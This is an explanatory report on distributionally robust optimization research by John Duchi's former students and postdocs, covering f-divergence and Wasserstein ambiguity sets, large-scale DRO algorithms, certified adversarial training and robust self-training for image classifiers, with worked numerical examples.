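# John Duchi's students and their influence on robust and reliable machine learning

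## Who are Duchi's students, and what problem did they work on?

John Duchi is a statistician and optimization researcher who has taught at Stanford University since 2014. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Berkeley under Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, and with Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer he wrote the 2011 paper that introduced AdaGrad, a well-known algorithm for training machine-learning models. He and his students began publishing on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) around 2016, according to his publication list (Duchi, 2025). DRO trains a model for the worst case over many plausible versions of the data. Operations researchers had already studied it for years, and Duchi's students and postdocs helped bring it into machine learning. Several of them also worked on related reliability problems in attacks on classifiers, safety tests for self-driving cars and error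 bars for predictions.

### The trouble with averages

Most machine-learning models come out of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Write $Z=(X,Y)$ for one training example, an input with its outcome, and $\ell(\theta;Z)$ for the loss, a number that grows with the error that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on that example. ERM picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

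$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;Z_i).$$

A model can have a low average loss and still do very badly on a small group. Suppose a hospital has nine city patients for every rural one, and two candidate models. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on each city patient and 0.9 on each rural patient. Model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. Over all patients, A averages 0.18 and B averages 0.21, so ERM picks A. If the hospital then opens a rural clinic and the rural share rises to three in ten, A's average loss rises to 0.34, but B's rises only to 0.23.

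The new clinic is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Often nobody has labelled the groups involved or knows that they exist. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) were concerned with hidden subpopulations, unforeseen changes in the inputs, and drift over time. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites several studies in which even state-of-the-art systems for vision, language modelling and question answering performed significantly worse under shift.

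It matters what has changed. In a covariate shift, or X-shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. A program that learned to recognize dogs from daytime photographs faces an X-shift when it has to work at night, because the pictures are darker but what counts as a dog hasn't changed. In a Y|X-shift, the same input comes to predict a different outcome. For example, suppose a bank predicts loan defaults from income and rent. After the largest employer in town closes, an applicant carries a different risk from someone who submitted an identical form before the closure, because the form has no field for the employer's financial health.

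*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which Namkoong co-wrote, describes X-shifts as the main kind in computer vision, since people label images consistently wherever the images come from. Y|X-shifts are the main kind in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. The paper adds that Y|X-shifts are hard to handle because the original data may contain little information about the new relation between input and outcome. This is a problem for any method, including DRO, that has to prepare for a shift before seeing it.

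### What DRO minimizes

DRO replaces the average over the training data with a worst case:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]$ is the expected loss of the model if the data came from a distribution $Q$. The supremum, which for most purposes means the maximum, picks out the $Q$ on which that model does worst. The outer minimum then selects the model whose worst case is least bad. All the modelling judgement sits in $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set, which is the collection of distributions over which DRO takes the worst case. It is usually a ball around the training distribution:

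$$\mathcal{P}=\{Q:\ D(Q,\widehat{P}_n)\le\rho\}.$$

Here $\widehat{P}_n$ puts weight $1/n$ on each training example, $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $\widehat{P}_n$, and the radius $\rho$ sets how large a shift the model should withstand. For any of the measures below, setting $\rho = 0$ leaves only $\widehat{P}_n$ in the ball, so DRO reduces to ERM.

Much of the work of Duchi's group uses an f-divergence for $D$. If $P$ gives example $i$ the weight $p_i$ and $Q$ gives it $q_i$, then

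$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The ratio $q_i/p_i$ is the factor by which $Q$ counts the example up or down, and $f$ sets the price of doing so. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the two most common choices: $f(t)=t\log t$ yields the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ the χ² divergence. (Operations researchers tend to write φ for $f$ and speak of φ-divergences.)

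In the hospital example, raising the rural share from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a χ² divergence of $0.9\,(0.7/0.9-1)^2+0.1\,(0.3/0.1-1)^2\approx 0.44$. At that radius, the worst-case loss is 0.34 for model A and 0.23 for model B, so DRO picks B. DRO already picks B once the radius $\rho$ passes about 0.02, which is enough to raise the rural share to one in seven. The data don't need a column marked "rural", because the worst case puts more weight on whichever examples have high losses.

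That last property is also a weakness, because a mislabelled record has a high loss too. With the χ² divergence and a radius of $n-1$, the ball includes the distribution that puts all its weight on a single training example, so DRO minimizes the largest individual loss and one typing error can determine the result. A very small radius offers hardly any protection. The right radius depends on a future shift, so the training data alone are not enough to choose it.

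### Reweighting data and moving data

The main alternative to an f-divergence is the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving the mass of one distribution so that it becomes another. To compute it one needs a cost $c(z,z')$ for turning an example $z$ into $z'$, such as the distance between them. In its simplest form,

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\big[c(Z,Z')\big],$$

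where $\pi$ runs over all the plans for carrying the mass of $P$ onto $Q$.

An f-divergence ball allows only reweighting of the observed data, while a Wasserstein ball also allows data points to move to new values. For example, suppose three temperature readings of 20, 22 and 30 degrees have equal weight. If the hottest reading becomes 33, a third of the mass moves three degrees, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The χ² divergence is infinite because 33 never occurred in the data, so no χ² ball of finite radius contains the new distribution. If instead the readings stay the same and the weight on 30 doubles to two thirds, the χ² divergence is only 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance is 3, because a sixth of the mass moves ten degrees and another sixth moves eight. A Wasserstein ball of radius 1 therefore contains the distribution with the hotter reading but not the reweighted one.

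A central criticism of f-divergences in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) is that they can miss the cases that matter. If the training distribution gives a point no weight, every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball also gives it no weight. This objection applies only when $f(t)$ grows faster than $t$, as it does for both Kullback-Leibler and χ². *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that one can build more general sets without that condition.

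The choice should depend on the expected shift. Reweighting can make a few night photographs in the training set count for more, but it cannot help if there are none. A Wasserstein ball would still contain darkened versions of the daytime pictures. However, it requires a sensible measure of how far apart two examples are, which is far from obvious for medical records. Duchi's students used f-divergences mainly for hidden groups and the Wasserstein distance to defend against small, deliberate changes to the input.

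### DRO before Duchi's group

DRO predates Duchi's group. The oldest ambiguity sets constrain moments, such as the mean and the variance. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces them to Isii in the early 1960s and to Karlin and Studden in 1966, who wanted to prove that certain generalized Chebyshev inequalities were as tight as possible. These inequalities bound probabilities using only moments. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye later made moment sets practical for data-driven decisions by constraining the mean and covariance while allowing for estimation error.

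*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* calls it curious that the moment approach treats some moments as known exactly and everything else about the distribution as unknown. The first part of this criticism is too harsh on Delage and Ye, whose sets allow a margin around the estimated moments. The second part seems right to me, because a large dataset holds much more information than its mean and covariance.

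(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The second half stands, since any large dataset holds much more information than its mean and covariance.")

Balls around the training distribution keep that extra information. Calafiore used the Kullback-Leibler divergence for robust portfolio selection in 2007, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) recounts. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues showed that linear optimization problems with f-divergence sets remain tractable for most choices of $f$, a result that *Decomposition Algorithm for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric* (2017) also highlights. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn developed Wasserstein sets from 2015, and Jose Blanchet and colleagues worked on them in the same years as Duchi's group. Namkoong and Duchi's first DRO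 paper, on stochastic gradient methods for f-divergence sets, came out in 2016. Researchers still had to work out how to solve such problems with the large datasets and models of machine learning, and what a finite sample could guarantee about new data.

### The people

In *Students and Postdoctoral Researchers*, Duchi lists fourteen former doctoral students, three former postdocs and one former master's student. Many of them worked on other subjects, especially privacy and optimization theory. The eight below did the work on robustness and reliability that this report covers.

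| Person | Training with Duchi | Joint adviser | Main contribution | Latest listed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hongseok Namkoong | PhD, management science and engineering, 2019 | Peter Glynn | f-divergence DRO for learning | Assistant professor, Columbia Business School |
| Yair Carmon | PhD, electrical engineering, 2020 | Aaron Sidford | Fast DRO algorithms; unlabelled data against attacks | Assistant professor, Tel Aviv University; researcher, Safe Superintelligence |
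| Aman Sinha | PhD, electrical engineering, 2020 | None listed | Certified defence against attacks; vehicle testing | Waymo |
| Maxime Cauchois | PhD, statistics, 2022 | None listed | Prediction sets that stay valid under shift | Two Sigma |
| Suyash Gupta | PhD, statistics, 2022 | None listed | Prediction sets, with Cauchois | Senior AI researcher, LinkedIn |
| Daniel Levy | PhD, computer science, 2022 | Percy Liang | Large-scale DRO, with Carmon | Co-founder and president, Safe Superintelligence |
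| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Postdoc, 2016–2019 | Percy Liang | DRO for groups without labels | Assistant professor, Stanford University |
| Fanny Yang | Postdoc, 2019 | Percy Liang | The trade-off between robustness and accuracy | Assistant professor, ETH Zurich |

Namkoong is the person most closely tied to DRO. Duchi and Glynn advised Namkoong, who spent a year as a research scientist at Facebook before moving to Columbia in 2020 (Namkoong, 2025). Carmon came to robustness from optimization theory and now describes the aim as making machine learning and optimization algorithms robust and reliable. The roboticist Russ Tedrake was among the advisers on Sinha's thesis, *Safety-critical machine learning* (Sinha, 2020). Sinha founded Trustworthy AI before joining Waymo, the self-driving car company.

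Cauchois and Gupta worked on the stage after training. In *Confident and reliable statistical predictions in changing environments*, Cauchois (2022) observed that research concentrates on choosing and fitting models, and argued that validating models and detecting their failures matter more as decisions become more critical. In *Reliability and stability in statistical and machine learning problems*, Gupta (2022) combined DRO with causal inference and with conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Gupta lists LinkedIn as the current employer and Amazon as the previous one, though Duchi's list still places Gupta at Amazon.

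Levy has moved furthest from academia. Stanford dates Levy's thesis, *Advancing optimization for modern machine learning* (Levy, 2021), a year earlier than the degree date Duchi gives. Levy went to OpenAI, then founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Gross in June 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). Gross left the next year, and Levy became president (Hemmadi, 2025, *Sutskever becomes Safe Superintelligence CEO*). Globes reported that by August 2026 the company had raised $7 billion and had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

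Five of the eight had a second adviser, so "Duchi's group" is a loose term. Hashimoto wrote his best-known DRO paper from his Stanford years, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), with Megha Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang, but not Duchi. Other people wrote important papers with the group but are not on Duchi's list of former students and postdocs, so this report counts them as coauthors. Aditi Raghunathan worked with Carmon and Yang on robustness to attacks, Riccardo Volpi with Namkoong on unfamiliar image domains, and Matthew O'Kelly with Sinha on vehicle testing.

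## How did Namkoong and his coauthors make f-divergence DRO usable for learning?

For each candidate model, the DRO objective requires finding the worst distribution in the ball. With a million training examples, that means choosing a million weights. Ben-Tal and others had already used convex duality to replace this search with a minimum over two numbers. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* (*Annals of Statistics*, 2021), Duchi and Namkoong reduced the two numbers to one. Their result also makes it much easier to see what DRO does to a model.

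### A threshold on the losses

They worked with a family of f-divergences that has one adjustable exponent, $k>1$:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

For large $t$ this grows like $t^k$, so a smaller $k$ makes heavy reweighting cheaper and the ball bigger. At $k=2$ it is $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, which is half the χ² divergence as defined earlier. For a ball of radius $\rho$ around a distribution $P$, the worst-case expected loss is

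$$\sup_{Q:\,D_{f_k}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\eta}\Big\{c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\},$$

with $k_*=k/(k-1)$ and $c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. The notation $(x)_+$ means $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. An example with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ therefore adds nothing to the expectation, and an example above it counts according to its excess.

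The right side replaces the unseen distributions on the left with an expression in $P$ alone, which depends on the upper tail of the losses. Protecting a model against every shift in the ball therefore amounts to lowering its loss on the cases where it already does badly.

Take $k=2$ and $\rho=0.5$, and two models whose losses differ between a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%:

| | Loss on the 90% | Loss on the 10% | Mean | Worst case |
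|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.190 | 0.460 |
| Model B | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.238 | 0.292 |

ERM picks A and DRO picks B. For A, the best threshold is $\eta=-0.08$. The majority's loss exceeds it by 0.18 and the minority's by 1.08, so the formula gives $\sqrt2\,\sqrt{0.9\cdot0.18^2+0.1\cdot1.08^2}-0.08=0.46$. The minority's excess is six times the majority's, so the worst case multiplies the minority's weight relative to the majority's by six, which raises its share from 10% to 40%. The threshold rises with the radius, and at $\rho=4.5$ it reaches the majority's loss of 0.1, so the majority's weight falls to zero.

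The radius $\rho$ can also be interpreted as setting a minimum subpopulation size. With this divergence, the ball contains every subpopulation that makes up at least $1/(1+2\rho)$ of the data, which is half at $\rho=0.5$ and a tenth at $\rho=4.5$.

Letting $k$ go to infinity, with a suitably scaled radius, gives a simpler measure already long used in finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For the worst fifth of people, it is 0.55 under A and 0.31 under B.

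### A shrinking radius, for sampling error

Even without distribution shift, a training sample differs from the population by chance. This difference shrinks as the sample grows, so a ball meant to cover it should shrink too. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) set the radius to $\rho/n$ for a sample of size $n$ and showed that this gives a confidence interval for the true optimal loss. The interval runs from the best model's expected loss under the most favourable distribution in the ball to the best model's expected loss under the least favourable one. If the best model is unique, the probability that the interval contains the true optimal loss approaches exactly the chosen confidence level as $n$ grows. Earlier work on the same sets had only bounded this probability.

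For 95% confidence, $\rho$ is 3.84 with the unhalved χ² divergence. If 1,000 people had model A's losses, the interval for A's expected loss would run from 0.173 to 0.207, the same interval the textbook formula gives. At this radius the worst case is 0.207 for A and 0.241 for B, so DRO now picks A, as ERM does. It would pick B only if the sample had fewer than about 78 people, because A's losses vary more and a small sample gives a less precise estimate of their mean.

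Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, turned this preference for steady losses into a training method. The conference version won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2017. With the halved divergence and radius $\rho/n$, they showed that the robust loss is

$$\text{mean loss}+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n}}$$

up to an error of order $1/n$, for bounded losses. The derivation is short. Write each weight as $1/n+u_i$, where the changes $u_i$ add up to zero. The reweighted loss is then the mean plus $\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most the length of the vector $u$, which the radius caps at $\sqrt{2\rho}/n$, times the length of the vector of deviations, which is $\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. Multiplying the two gives the variance term. The bound is exact when each $u_i$ is proportional to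 $\ell_i-\bar\ell$, unless this would push some weight below zero.

Maurer and Pontil had already proposed penalizing the variance directly. But the penalized loss is generally not convex, even when $\ell$ is, so an optimizer can get stuck in a poor local minimum. The robust loss is convex whenever $\ell$ is, because each reweighting gives a weighted average of convex functions, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

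The gain is largest when some model has both a low expected loss and a low variance. Duchi and Namkoong constructed a problem in which the robust method's excess loss falls like $\log n/n$, while ERM's falls like $1/\sqrt n$. They also noted that the robust method adds a bias in classical problems where ERM is already as efficient as possible.

### A fixed radius, for real shift

More data from the old city hospital will not show who comes to the new rural clinic. The radius has to stay fixed as $n$ grows to guard against that kind of change, as it does in Duchi and Namkoong's *Annals* paper. The two uses are easy to confuse because they share a formula, but a radius of $\rho/n$ gives a guarantee only for the original population, not for one that has shifted permanently.

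Fixing the radius can make learning slower. For bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong proved that the worst-case loss of the trained model approaches the best possible one at the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in general. For the χ² divergence $k_*=2$, so the rate is the familiar $1/\sqrt n$ and halving the error takes four times the data. At $k=1.5$ the ball is bigger, $k_*$ is 3, and halving the error takes eight times the data. The slowdown comes from rare, large losses. A case with a probability of one in ten thousand can dominate the worst case and still be missing from a sample of a thousand.

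This theory doesn't determine $k$ or $\rho$, and the two authors called the choice an important open question. One of their rules of thumb is to sort the training data by outcome into five groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the setting that performs best on its worst held-out group. This uses variation within the training data as a proxy for future shift, though the two may not be similar.

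They tested the method on digit recognition. The training set had 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and they replaced between none and 10% of these with typewritten ones. The classifiers were linear models on top of features from a neural network, and had no information about which images were typed. With $\rho=50$, the ball contains any subpopulation larger than about 1% of the data. The error rates on typewritten test digits were:

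| Typed share of training data | ERM, all digits | DRO, all digits | ERM, digit 9 | DRO, digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

On handwritten digits DRO lost at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, which is a good trade, though less dramatic than the results for digit 9 suggest. With no typed digits in training, the overall gain was only about half a point, and on the digit 6 DRO had a higher error than ERM, at 38.39% against 35.63%. This is to be expected, since DRO can only reweight its training data. Even with typed digits in training, the gains over all digits were mostly between one and two points. The authors suspected that this was because typewritten digits are not the worst case that DRO optimizes for.

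### Training on large datasets

ERM scales to huge datasets because stochastic gradient methods don't have to compute the full average at each step. They use a minibatch, a small random sample, and over many batches the gradients average out to the full gradient. This fails for DRO because whether an example belongs to the worst-off part of the data depends on all the other losses, and a small batch often contains no examples from that part.

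Model A's worst-case loss at $\rho=0.5$ is 0.46, but small batches underestimate it. A batch of one person leaves nothing to reweight, so the robust loss averages 0.19, the same as the ordinary mean. The average is 0.27 with batches of two and 0.39 with batches of ten. Minibatch gradients are also biased, because their average is the gradient of the small-batch objective rather than the full one.

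The threshold formula still has the problem for χ² balls because it takes a root of an expectation. The older two-number dual is a plain expectation, but it divides by a multiplier that can approach zero, and Namkoong and Duchi had found that stochastic gradient methods failed to converge on it in practice. The algorithm in their first DRO paper, from 2016, worked well for a radius of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset, but for a large fixed radius its guarantee was worse than that of processing the whole dataset at every step.

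In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) found two ways around this. The first is to accept the bias but keep it small. They proved that the gap between the small-batch objective and the true one depends on the batch size and the radius but not on $N$, so a moderately large batch is enough for a dataset of any size.

Their second method adapts Blanchet and Glynn's version of multilevel Monte Carlo. Most steps use small batches, and a few randomly chosen steps use much larger ones. Each step computes the difference between the gradient for the whole batch and the average of the gradients for its two halves, then divides that difference by the probability of drawing a batch that size. Adding this correction to the gradient from a small batch gives an estimate that equals, on average, the gradient of a very large batch, while the expected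 computation grows only with the logarithm of the large batch's size. For χ² balls the corrections can vary too much, so Levy and colleagues solved a version with a penalty on the divergence and searched for the penalty that matches the desired radius.

The full-batch method needs on the order of $N/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The new bounds are $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ for CVaR, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ for a χ² ball, where the known lower bound is $\rho/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, with $N=10^6$ examples, $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the χ² bound is a million evaluations, compared with ten billion for the full-batch method.

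In experiments on digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the stochastic methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than full-batch training. The plain minibatch method worked best in practice. Its bias was negligible with batches as small as ten, a much better result than the toy example would suggest, while the multilevel method had noisy gradients. The guarantees cover only convex losses and the experiments trained linear models, so they don't show how well the approach works for training a deep network from scratch.

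### Does DRO change the classifier at all?

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) argued in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO for classification often gives the same answer as ERM, in which case a fast algorithm for DRO is of little use. People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which corresponds to the 0-1 loss (one for a mistake, zero for a correct answer). Because every mistake has the same loss, the worst case moves weight from correct answers to mistakes, and the resulting error depends on how many mistakes there are, regardless of whom they affect. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error rises strictly with the ordinary error until the worst-case error reaches 100%, so DRO and ERM rank all classifiers below that ceiling identically.

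The two-model example gives the opposite result under this loss. Suppose the numbers in the table are error rates, so that A misclassifies 10% of the majority and everyone in the minority. At $\rho=0.5$, a classifier with error rate $e$ below one half has a worst-case error of $e+\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. This is 0.58 for A and 0.66 for B, so DRO picks A. A misclassified minority member now has the same loss as a misclassified majority member. In the first version, everyone in the minority had a higher loss than anyone in the majority, so the losses identified the group.

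Hu and colleagues also studied the smoother substitutes normally used to train classifiers, such as the logistic loss. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. For restricted models with a single numerical output, any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which punishes large errors more. They concluded that in classification DRO mostly makes a model more sensitive to outliers. DRO had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight of their datasets.

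The theorem for the 0-1 loss is exact, and it rules out choosing between trained classifiers by their worst-case error rate. The results for smoother losses are less damaging to DRO, because a linear model cannot represent every function and a steeper loss can lead it to a different compromise between groups. Something like this presumably happened with the typewritten digits, where DRO changed the error rate a good deal on the minority and very little on the majority. The objection is weaker still in regression, because the training loss is usually also the one that matters afterwards. Hu and colleagues accepted that DRO can give real robustness there if the data contain no outliers.

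That condition is hard to meet. Suppose 1% of the records in the example are mislabelled and have a loss of 3 under model B. At $\rho=0.5$, the worst case makes these records count almost eleven times as much as before, so they receive most of the added weight. The genuine minority's weight rises by only about half, whereas it would have quadrupled without the mislabelled records.

Hu and colleagues attributed the problem to allowing DRO to reweight each example separately. They instead had the user sort the data into groups and let only the groups' shares change, an approach similar to the later Group DRO. In the example, DRO would then have to reweight the minority as a whole, and it would pick B even under the 0-1 loss. On the *adult* dataset, with the two classes as groups, this cut the worst-case error from 30.4% under ERM to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

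### Letting only the inputs shift

Named groups give up the main attraction of f-divergence DRO, which is that it can protect groups nobody has labelled. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, looked for a narrower set that keeps it. They allowed only X-shifts. The worst case then runs over all subpopulations of inputs with a share of at least $\alpha_0$, and its dual is

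$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\eta\big)_+\Big]+\eta\Big\}.$$

This is CVaR again, except that the threshold applies to the expected loss at each input instead of the loss on each example. One wrong label among many similar patients barely changes their expected loss, so it no longer gets much weight, while a group of patients for whom the model is usually wrong still does.

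They illustrated the difference with a line fitted to two groups. A noisy majority of 85% lies on the right, and a minority of 15% with no noise lies on the left, where the trend runs the other way. ERM fits only the right side. Ordinary DRO gives more weight to points with high losses, which are mostly noisy points on the right, so it also fails to fit the minority. Of the three methods, only the new one fits both sides.

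The difficulty is that $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]$ is unknown, because most datasets contain only one outcome for each input. Duchi and colleagues therefore assumed that similar inputs have similar expected losses. Their method can move some of an example's loss to nearby examples, with a penalty that increases with distance, and it applies the threshold to the remaining loss. A smoothness constant sets the penalty. When the constant is zero, the method reduces to ERM, and as the constant goes to infinity, it becomes ordinary DRO.

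The guarantee for this method is weak when there are many input variables. With $d$ variables and $n$ examples, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ at best, so halving it with nine variables takes about a thousand times as much data. But in simulations with 50 variables and more than 1,000 examples, the method beat both ERM and ordinary DRO on the worst 5% of cases.

The most telling test used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend. The authors split the test data in seven ways, by attributes such as age, race and sex, and recorded the error on the worse-off side of each split. ERM's error was about 38% on most splits. Ordinary DRO with the χ² divergence was worse than ERM on all seven, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which fits the warning from Hu and colleagues. The new method, at its better smoothness setting, improved on ERM by 1.1 to 2.6 points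 on six splits but showed no gain on the split between young people and everyone else, where ERM's error was highest at 44.6%. (The authors report a 3% improvement for age, but their table does not show one.) The gains are modest and depend on choosing the smoothness constant well.

The method's assumption is also doubtful for COMPAS. Income and neighbourhood affect reoffending, differ between groups and are missing from the data, so a change in the mix of people can also cause a Y|X-shift. Duchi and colleagues raised this problem and added a version that allows hidden variables to change the expected loss by up to a chosen amount $\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, this version becomes ordinary DRO, which is sensitive to noisy examples. In tabular data, where Y|X-shifts are the main kind, $\delta$ would often have to be large.

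## How did Sinha, Carmon, Cauchois and Gupta extend the work to attacks, safety tests and prediction sets?

Reweighting the training data does not protect against someone who makes new inputs. An attacker can change an image too slightly for people to notice and still cause a neural network to misclassify it. The usual defence is adversarial training, which perturbs each training image to raise its loss and then trains on the result. Early versions used heuristic searches that could miss the worst perturbation, and finding it is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a very common component. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) used the Wasserstein distance to develop a version with a guarantee. They presented the paper, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, at the ICLR conference in 2018.

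### Moving each training point

Minimizing the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of a chosen radius is too hard for deep networks. Sinha and his coauthors therefore dropped the fixed radius and charged a price $\gamma$ for each unit of movement. This splits the problem into a separate one for each training example $z_0$:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

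Training alternates between two steps. The first uses gradient ascent to move an example to the point that maximizes this expression. The second updates the parameters with an ordinary gradient step computed at that point. The label stays the same because changing it carries an infinite penalty.

Suppose the loss is $z^2/2$, the cost is $(z-z_0)^2/2$ and the example sits at $z_0=1$. The maximum is then at $z=\gamma/(\gamma-1)$:

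| Price $\gamma$ | Moved point | Loss there | Penalty | $\phi_\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.781 | 0.156 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | none | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

Without any movement the loss is 0.5. At $\gamma=1$ the expression reduces to $z-\tfrac12$, which grows forever.

The penalty weight $\gamma$ has to exceed the smoothness constant $L$, which limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the input moves. In the example, $L$ is 1. The loss curves upward at a rate of at most $L$, and subtracting the penalty bends it downward at a rate of at least $\gamma$. When $\gamma>L$, the difference therefore has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. When $\gamma<L$, there can be many peaks, and the method becomes a heuristic like competing methods. But a large $\gamma$ also keeps inputs from moving far, so the guarantee holds only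 for small perturbations. The guarantee also requires smooth components in place of ReLUs.

The certificate comes from duality. For every radius $\rho$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\widehat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i).$$

This holds because, for any $Q$ in the ball, the expected loss minus $\gamma$ times the distance from $Q$ to the data is at most the average of the $\phi_\gamma$. That distance is at most $\rho$, so the expected loss is at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the average, which is easy to compute once the points have moved. In the example with $\gamma=5$, the moved points are at a distance of 0.031 from the original data, and at that radius the bound is 0.781, exactly the worst case. At a radius of 0.5, the same $\gamma$ gives a bound of 3.125, although the true worst case is 2. The bound is always valid but is tight only when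 the radius is close to the distance between the moved points and the original data.

A guarantee for new data needs an extra term for sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Sinha and colleagues conceded that this term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out of their plots of the certificate. Computing the bound on a test set avoids the term, but the bound then covers only those test examples.

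Their main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They compared the method with ERM and three existing kinds of adversarial training, and all five classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Under attack, all four adversarially trained networks beat ERM. The new method had the lowest error against small perturbations but did worse than the other three against large ones. Even at the chosen $\gamma$, the inner problem had its single peak for only 98% of the training images. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

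### Extra images without labels

Classifiers are harder to defend against attacks on photographs than on digits. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the best models of early 2019 correctly classified little more than half of the attacked test images. One possible reason was a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues had proved, for a simple model with two Gaussian clouds of points, that robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification.

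Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that in the same model the additional examples don't need labels. The intuition is that a robust classifier has to give the same answer all around an image, and one can enforce this without knowing what the image shows. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
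2. Use it to label the extra images.
3. Train a second model robustly on everything.

They used a classifier to pick 500,000 extra images from a collection of 80 million, choosing those that resembled the ten classes. For the third step they used TRADES, an existing method that penalizes the model when its prediction changes between an image and the worst nearby image.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
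|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The projected-gradient attack took repeated small steps that raised the loss, while keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original. The authors had tuned it against their own model, which makes the seven-point gain more believable. The last row shows that extra data alone does not bring robustness.

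A second experiment used photographs of house numbers to measure how much the missing labels matter. A model trained on 73,000 labelled images was 75.3% accurate under a weaker attack. Adding 531,000 images with machine-made labels raised accuracy to 86.0%, and replacing those labels with the true ones raised it only to 86.4%.

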